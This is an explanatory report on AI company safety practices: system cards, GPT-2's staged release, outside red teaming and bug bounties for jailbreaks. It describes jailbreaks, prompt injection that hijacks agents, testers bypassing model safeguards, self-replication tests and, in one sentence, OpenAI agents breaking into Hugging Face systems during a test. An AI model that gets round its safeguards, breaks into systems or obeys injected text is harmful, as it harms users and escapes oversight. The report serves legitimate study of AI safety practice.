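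In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would rule out the "experimental" exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Its spokesperson had not addressed the latter point when Fortune asked in April.

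OpenAI relied on a different definition when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying none was needed because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The White House pledge covered only models beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI's argument was stronger than Google's. But it lets a company decide for itself which of its widely used models require a report. OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after the tool launched.

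xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card and published one in August. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it for its lack of detail.

Criticism may have had some effect on what companies published later. In May 2025, a month after the complaints about GPT-4.1, OpenAI opened a web page for its safety test results and promised to update it regularly, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. It later documented the GPT-Live voice models and GPT-5.1, which was a modest update. Google produced a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't prove that criticism caused the change, because more capable models and approaching legislation gave companies other reasons to publish. Neither Google nor OpenAI conceded that it had broken a promise.

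### What the law now adds

Legislators have since made part of this practice mandatory. The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice require documentation from developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so publishing one three weeks late could now break the law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the California legislators' reasoning that major developers had made publication an industry practice, but "not all developers" reported consistently or in enough detail.

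These duties reach few of the models on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues note that the European rules apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Californian rules mainly to those trained with more than 10²⁶. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the AI Act mostly just encourages open-source developers to provide model cards. Legal duties may also move information out of public view. The nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure.

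### Applying the six tests

The evidence of borrowing is unusually clear. Hugging Face credits the 2018 paper "Model Cards for Model Reporting" in its instructions and employed the paper's lead author. OpenAI used the same name for its GPT-2 and GPT-3 cards years before the White House asked companies for such reports, so a common cause is unlikely to explain those cards. A common cause is much more plausible for companies that published their first system card after July 2023, when several labs promised the White House similar reports.

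There is weaker evidence that companies will publish cards even when doing so is inconvenient. A good model card takes less than an hour to write if the developer already has the information. A system card requires weeks of testing, but a lab may need many of those tests anyway to find faults in its product. Delaying a launch to finish a card would be stronger evidence. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI could each have held a model until its card was ready, but all three released the model first. None of them abandoned the practice altogether.

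Outsiders can see whether a company has published a card, but they can rarely verify its claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, an overlap that can inflate scores.

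Together, the tests suggest that companies did borrow the card from one another, but that few let it affect when they released a model. The practice has still given critics a standard to hold companies to. Because people had come to expect a card with every major model, reporters noticed within days when Google's was missing and could quote the promises the company appeared to have broken. Cards also reinforce other safety practices, since labs commonly use them to report red-teaming results and whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so outsiders get that information late when a card is late.

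## The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text in coherent English for a page or more. AI researchers normally put a trained model online with the paper describing it, but OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, saying that people might misuse the larger ones. It released the other three over the next nine months. Several other labs held back similar models, while others built copies of GPT-2 and released them for free. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, by a different method.

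### Four releases in nine months

The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in February 2019 had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (OpenAI first counted 117 million). That was about 8% of the 1.5 billion in the largest version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing only the small version because of the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It also withheld the training code and data. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks.

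*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to study the staged release and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work. A senior OpenAI employee described generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and alarming colleagues with the results. The same employee said that withholding the model was also symbolic, because OpenAI wanted the field to practise caution before there were more dangerous models to release. OpenAI staff had also seen Google researchers mention generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and wanted to raise the risks first.

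OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release" in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version. It judged the risk of misuse to be well below that of the full model, and noted that many groups could already train something as capable. It also offered the two larger versions to selected research partners and published sample text from all four sizes, so that others could work on detecting machine-written text.

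The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group in the Cornell study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the figure doesn't describe the model's unaided output. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released this one, after it found useful applications and no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

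Detection was a weak defence. OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing ones reached the low to mid-90s. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 articles are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 950 of them, along with 4,950 written by people, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written articles and only 99 human ones.

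OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. Readers in a Cornell survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small gain over the August version as a reason to release, though the gain over the May version was more than four times as large. Comparing each model only with what is already public makes each release easier to justify than the last.

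The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It published a model card with the full model and credited Mitchell and colleagues for the template.

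### Who followed and who did not

| Group | Month in 2019 | Model | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | A chatbot based on GPT-2 | Nothing larger than OpenAI had released |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | Grover, trained to write news articles | Smaller versions, training code and detectors; the largest version in September |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | June | An attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | No copy of the model |
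| AI21 Labs | August | HAIM, a text generator | A version with 345 million parameters |
| Nvidia | August | A GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters | Training code only |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | August | A copy of the full GPT-2 | The whole model |
| Salesforce | September | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | The whole model |

Hugging Face and AI21 Labs acknowledged that they were following OpenAI. Hugging Face wrote that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did, and an employee told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21 thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news, but followed its release policy "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. AI21 described its 345-million-parameter model as equivalent in size to the public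 versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

The Grover team also held back its larger models at first, though its lead author, Rowan Zellers, believed withholding them from researchers was the greater danger. He sent the largest model to researchers who asked for it by email, after looking up their names online. Nvidia's motive is less clear. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia had kept its model private to avoid bad publicity. But Nvidia sells the chips that train such models, so it could profit from publishing the code and had less to gain from giving away a finished model.

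Leahy announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the risks to him on a call but left him largely unconvinced. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued to Leahy that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that it mattered whether labs would feel able to take their time with more dangerous models later. Leahy decided to withhold his copy. He had also found that it was weak, and in his *Addendum* he judged it no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2.

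The two Brown students published their copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had written that nobody had yet released a model of that size. They had used computing power worth about $500,000, though one of them thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. Google had supplied it free, as it had for Leahy, so a much larger company was helping people catch up while OpenAI was asking the field to delay. According to the same student, Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its AI chips, which competed with Nvidia's.

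Salesforce took advice from the nonprofit Partnership on AI before releasing CTRL. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against misuse. Partnership on AI staff gave the company questions to consider, but a staff member told Shevlane that they had not recommended release.

Shevlane calls the episode a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

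### A trial of caution or a publicity stunt

Supporters valued the precedent more than the delay. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment". Clark said the field would need past examples when it had to handle far more powerful AI, and OpenAI was creating one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that progress in AI would not be sustainable unless researchers considered the possible misuse of what they released.

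Critics replied that delaying the release was futile. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Some researchers told Shevlane that governments should deal with misuse because scientists have no power to stop it. Others argued that AI models are knowledge, which benefits society. Shevlane answers that a model is also a working tool, which anyone can use once it is published.

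Many researchers also objected to being shut out. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before OpenAI published its research. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* noted that outsiders could not fully verify the results. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures, since such models were the best at recognising their own output. Shevlane doubts that open access always helps defenders more than attackers, because websites would have to run the detectors and future models might evade them. But he agrees that the restrictions weakened the policy. Both the Grover team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted to GPT-2.

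OpenAI itself chose which partners received early access to GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to models, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

The most common accusation in the press and on Twitter was that OpenAI wanted publicity, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion of Leahy's decision. OpenAI was raising money at the time, so the suspicion was reasonable. Shevlane suggests that the hostility also arose because calling a model unusually dangerous implies that it is unusually good, and academics already felt that company labs took too much credit. The interviews show that employees were worried about misuse before the launch, but this does not rule out that OpenAI also wanted attention.

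### Why release by size lapsed

Releasing a model in stages by size works only until someone else publishes an equivalent. By September 2019 anyone could download a model equivalent to the full GPT-2, and a senior OpenAI employee acknowledged that such models had contributed to the decision to release it. The lack of visible misuse also weakened the case for waiting. The original fear may still have been reasonable, since the delay may have helped and the model was still unreliable, but the lack of visible misuse gave other labs little reason to stage their own releases.

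GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so students with borrowed machines could not train such a model themselves. In June OpenAI began to offer access through an application programming interface (API), which kept the model on the company's computers while customers sent it text and received text back. OpenAI could vet developers, scan what they sent and cut off anyone who broke its rules. The API also let it block one use and allow another, whereas under staged release it had controlled only when everyone would get a model and could not take it back afterwards. Academics could study the model without receiving a copy, although they could not freely examine its inner workings.

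The API also made money. It began as an internal research tool in early 2020, and staff soon saw that it could be a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the senior employee acknowledged an incentive to show that the company could earn revenue. Another employee described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Both accounts are plausible, so the API is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a restriction that costs the company sales. The API also had a drawback for safety, because early customers' demonstrations made GPT-3 famous after its developers had tried to avoid attention by writing a deliberately dull paper.

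AI21 followed OpenAI again. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* describes AI21's plan to sell access to a larger model as a service. AI21 had limited a release in 2019 even though it thought the risk was overstated, but this time restricting access was also its way of competing.

In October 2019, with GPT-2's staged release still under way, Google openly published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. It later withheld LaMDA and PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, has said that ethical concerns were the main reason for keeping LaMDA private. Solaiman (2023) found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, had restricted language models more often since GPT-2. GPT-2's staged release may have encouraged this, but the models' rising commercial value would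 have produced the same trend.

In reaction to the restrictions, Meta, the volunteer group EleutherAI and the research collaboration BigScience released large language models in 2022 to give outside researchers the access that other companies had denied them. EleutherAI's founders included Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2.

Companies still sometimes used staged release. OpenAI used it in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and learned that people were using CLIP to steer image generators, which it had given little thought to. In 2022 Stability AI made its image generator Stable Diffusion available online and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked after 12 days. Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, wrote about these cases while working at Hugging Face, so knowledge of the practice had moved between companies with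 their staff.

### How the followers fare on the six tests

The evidence of borrowing is strong for Hugging Face and AI21, which said in 2019 that they were following OpenAI. It is much weaker for Nvidia, because the account of its motive comes from an OpenAI employee. A shared outside cause is unlikely to explain the timing. People were already worried about malicious use of AI, but AI21 took its limit of 345 million parameters from models its peers had released, not from a law or government request.

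Those who followed OpenAI's example gave up only some attention and goodwill for a few months, and the Hugging Face employee had expected OpenAI to release the full model soon anyway. Leahy's case is the best evidence that someone changed a decision, because he announced his plan to publish before others persuaded him to drop it, although the plan was easier to give up because his copy was weak. The record does not show that any measurement delayed an OpenAI release. The 72% credibility finding made OpenAI more cautious in principle, but it still went ahead with the August release and completed the final one within the few months it had planned.

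Staged release held up poorly when it became inconvenient. The Grover team published its largest model in September, citing the other models already available, while OpenAI was still holding back its own. Companies moved from staging releases by model size to controlling who could use a model and how, and they took this approach further in 2026 with models skilled at hacking.

Outsiders could confirm which versions anyone had published by downloading them, but they had no similar way to check OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's partners studied what GPT-2 could do and how readers responded, though the finding that nobody was seriously misusing it rested mainly on OpenAI's own observations.

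## Red teaming and testing by outsiders

At first, AI companies did their red teaming (trying to make their systems fail) with their own staff and other people they paid. From 2022 they let in outside experts, then government institutes and, in 2025, a direct competitor. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Companies have nearly always kept the power to decide what happens after the tests.

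### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea. In a penetration test they look for ways into a particular system, whereas a red team starts from an imagined attacker and maps the weaknesses that attacker could use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and cites security researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

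According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Two labs had already published studies under that name. In February 2022 DeepMind had one language model write questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The method needs little human labour, but as Feffer and colleagues point out, it usually requires full access to the model, and the classifier recognises only the kinds of offence in its training data.

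In a study published in August 2022, Anthropic instead had crowdworkers attack its research models through an interface. They worked under a time limit, and some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no such trend. Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks so that other developers could use them. Neither company was selling a chatbot at the time, so the two studies could not have delayed a launch.

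### The experts who tested GPT-4 and the crowd at DEF CON

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and international security to test the model. It used the results of early rounds to decide what to test next. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI then changed the model's training, for example so that GPT-4 would refuse more requests about dangerous chemicals.

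One group of testers came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. They tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and found it ineffective at this. The result was preliminary because they did not have the final version and could not train the model further for the task. The testing clearly changed the model, but OpenAI has not shown that any outsider's finding affected the launch date.

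Microsoft ran several rounds of red teaming on Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. Within days of the launch in February 2023, users had drawn threats and declarations of love from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Testers can miss a fault that the public soon finds because the public holds far more conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 would expose a certain fault, a team that holds 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a million users with one conversation each would meet it about 1,000 times. Skilled testers do better than chance, but finding no faults in a short exercise is still weak evidence that there are none.

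The largest public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Companies supplied eight language models, the organisers set the challenges, and about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to make the models fail. No model launch depended on the results. The organisers later reported that many successful attempts looked much like ordinary use.

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, including all of these, and found no common standard for reporting them. Companies published examples of harmful output from only three. They usually disclosed their spending on crowds of testers but not on experts. A team's make-up also affected what it found, since crowds with little time concentrated on easy targets and might leave harder ones untested.

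### The White House commitments and their scores

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and harm to society. Another was to reward people who report faults. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

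The July version covered only models beyond the state of the art, so it could leave out every model from a company behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a way to monitor compliance. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS (2023), warned that month that doing something on paper was very different from doing it well enough to reduce the main risks.

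*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. Three indicators were about red teaming: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether the red teaming covered the listed risks. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

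The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The six highest scorers overall, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that four of them founded it just after making the White House commitments. The commitments and the group may have reinforced each other, although the companies that joined also had the most advanced models and the largest safety teams.

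A low score may mean only that a company did not publish what it did, since just one of the eight commitments required public reports. The commitments also may not be the reason for a high score, since Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all red-teamed models before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether it changed their behavior.

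President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. The government later rescinded the order, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

### Governments, METR and a rival company

Government testers are arguably more independent than experts a company recruits. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before release.

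The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They chose their own tests, which covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. In most cases, the US testers bypassed the built-in safeguards and got answers the model should have refused. The institutes published their findings about four weeks after the release and noted that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses. Nothing in their report suggests that the safeguard finding delayed the release.

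In September 2025, OpenAI reported that government testers at CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of systems that the agent could reach during a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had received early access, but it did this red teaming on the released product.

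CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased, according to AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications and so has an interest in the growth of such testing. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary arrangement for companies to give national security agencies early access to models skilled at hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times's *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

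In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of the people using it. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, published a review of that report. Anthropic had chosen the question and written the argument, and METR judged whether the evidence supported it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the review could influence later reports but not that release. Unlike ordinary red teaming, such a review can expose a weak argument even if every test result in it is accurate.

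OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its own tests on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Both companies let a competitor publish any unflattering findings, which a company interested only in appearances would probably have avoided, though the models were already public, so no release depended on the results.

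### What companies had promised by December 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing such a body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for joint work on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

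The three companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised the president against a standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) covers the disagreement. The three companies then decided to go ahead without the government.

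The planners tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the planners had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body would shut competitors out of writing the standards.

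On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points cover internal controls, staff with the power to enforce them, outside assessment, and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Meta signed about two weeks after the reports that Zuckerberg opposed a standards body, which suggests that it expected the Joint Commitment to restrict it less than a standards body would.

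*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published in early December. The list names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls the deadlines binding, while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the whole accord nonbinding. "Nonbinding" fits better, since nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

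| Arrangement | What companies or legislators have agreed | What was operating in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by government institutes | Companies give access voluntarily, sometimes before release | Tests are under way, but the US government cannot block a release |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | By 31 December, a safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls; by 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, a board review | The deadlines exist, but there is no date by which an auditor must finish |
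| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 | The body does not exist yet, and its powers are undecided |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles, including human control of AI and accountability | The text is public, and it creates no regulatory system |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year | The audit duty starts in 2028 |

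The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles held with technology companies in Scotland in September. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published by the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, names them only as contributors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had also signed a Paris Call for AI Safety in November, promising ways to shut systems down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call was too weak.

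Opinions of the Joint Commitment are mixed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Of the arrangements in the table, only the Illinois law will make outside audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.

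### One name for very different work

"Red teaming" can describe both a DEF CON visitor testing a model for 50 minutes and a biologist testing one for weeks. Feffer and colleagues argue that the term is too vague to support regulation. The definition in Biden's executive order, for instance, did not cover who should do the testing, what resources they need, or how a company should respond to what they find. They write that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

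*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that companies concentrate on technical faults in models, although red teaming began as a way to question an entire plan, including how people would use a system. On this view, even months of expert testing could examine too little.

Practitioners reply that red teaming finds real faults. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products and acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts. It argues that red teaming adds to standard test scores by imitating real attacks on a whole product. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

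These positions are compatible. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming may work well in private, and they object mainly to the public claims companies and governments make about it. A company's statement that it red-teamed its model reveals almost nothing by itself, so they propose that companies also answer a list of questions about which version the testers had, how much time and access they got, what they found, and who was responsible for fixing it.

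### Results on the six tests

There is good evidence that early red teaming practice moved between labs. Ethan Perez led DeepMind's 2022 study and, after joining Anthropic, co-wrote its study later that year. The White House commitments are a likely common cause for companies that first reported red teaming after July 2023. The 2026 pledges also had shared causes, including the White House's invitation to sign and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test.

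Outside testing placed real burdens on some companies, such as months of expert work on GPT-4 or the risk of bad publicity from a rival's tests. The findings also led to changes in training and to urgent repairs. But no published account of these exercises describes a company postponing a launch because of what outsiders found.

Companies have sometimes compromised on testing when careful testing would have taken more time. According to a New York Times report based on company emails and summarised by Duball, OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, and the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. This evidence covers only one company.

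Red teaming by outsiders should be the practice easiest to confirm externally, but most testers depend on the company for access and some for payment. The auditors under the Joint Commitment will work for the companies they examine. Outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, so hiring an auditor is not enough by itself. An audit would be stronger evidence if the auditor could choose the tests, publish the results without the company's approval and report before the release.

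Outside testing reinforces other practices because system cards and scaling policies both rely on its results. If the tests are weak, both documents will make a model look safer than it is.

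## Bug bounties for AI models

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting faults. Software companies had run them for many years before Twitter adapted the idea to an AI system in 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay people who can get past their models' safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated system had done better than its bounty participants, so companies may come to rely less on outsiders for this work.

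### Why a harmful answer is not an ordinary bug

A company that runs a software bug bounty first publishes the bounty's scope, meaning the products people may test and the faults the company will pay for. Someone who finds a fault reports it privately, with steps to reproduce it. Staff repeat the steps, grade the fault's severity, pay the finder and repair the code. Companies often hire a platform such as HackerOne to receive and sort the reports.

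Language models complicate most of these steps. A programmer can usually trace a software fault to particular lines of code and rewrite them, but a harmful answer comes from billions of parameters, and nobody can point to the ones responsible. The same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. The problem may also have no lasting fix. A company can train its model to resist one jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block) and find that a reworded version still works.

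One response is to repair the safeguards around the model. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic said bounty reports would help it update its classifiers, the separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. If a repair was not ready immediately, the company would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules.

A bounty program also has to specify how reliably a fault must recur. OpenAI pays for attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. A malicious web page that hijacked one in ten agents would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 1,000 agents if 10,000 read it.

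Severity is even harder to settle. Software companies commonly grade faults on a shared scale, but when Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks in 2026, it noted that developers had no agreed way to describe how serious one is. Without a shared scale, nobody can tell whether a jailbreak that one company calls serious would count as serious at another.

Researchers also need legal protection, because asking a model for help with a weapon to see whether it refuses may break the company's terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people for research done in good faith.

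### The programmes from 2021 to 2026

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, got the idea for the company's 2021 bounty at the hacker conference DEF CON three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Participants looked for harms caused by Twitter's photo-cropping tool, and prizes totalled $7,000, as Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports. The winner showed that the tool favoured people who looked slim, young and feminine, according to ForkLog. Bias in the tool was much easier to measure than harm from a chatbot because the tool did only one narrow task.

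OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in April 2023. It excluded problems with the content of its models' answers because, it said, they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly. Google extended its own bounty to generative AI that October and gave AI products a separate programme two years later. Google also excluded jailbreaks that affect only the person who carries them out.

In August 2024, Anthropic paid specifically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Participants tested safeguards that the company had not yet released.

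| Programme | What it covered | Top payment | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, July 2021 | Harms from a photo-cropping tool | $3,500 | Anyone registered with HackerOne |
| OpenAI, April 2023 | Security flaws, but not model behaviour | $20,000 at launch | The public |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Jailbreaks of its classifiers, in eight levels | $20,000 | The public |
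| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5 for ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Google, October 2025 | Security flaws and abuse of AI products | $30,000 | The public |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Researchers who apply |
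| OpenAI, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and later models, on biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |

The $7,500 figure for OpenAI's March 2026 programme comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

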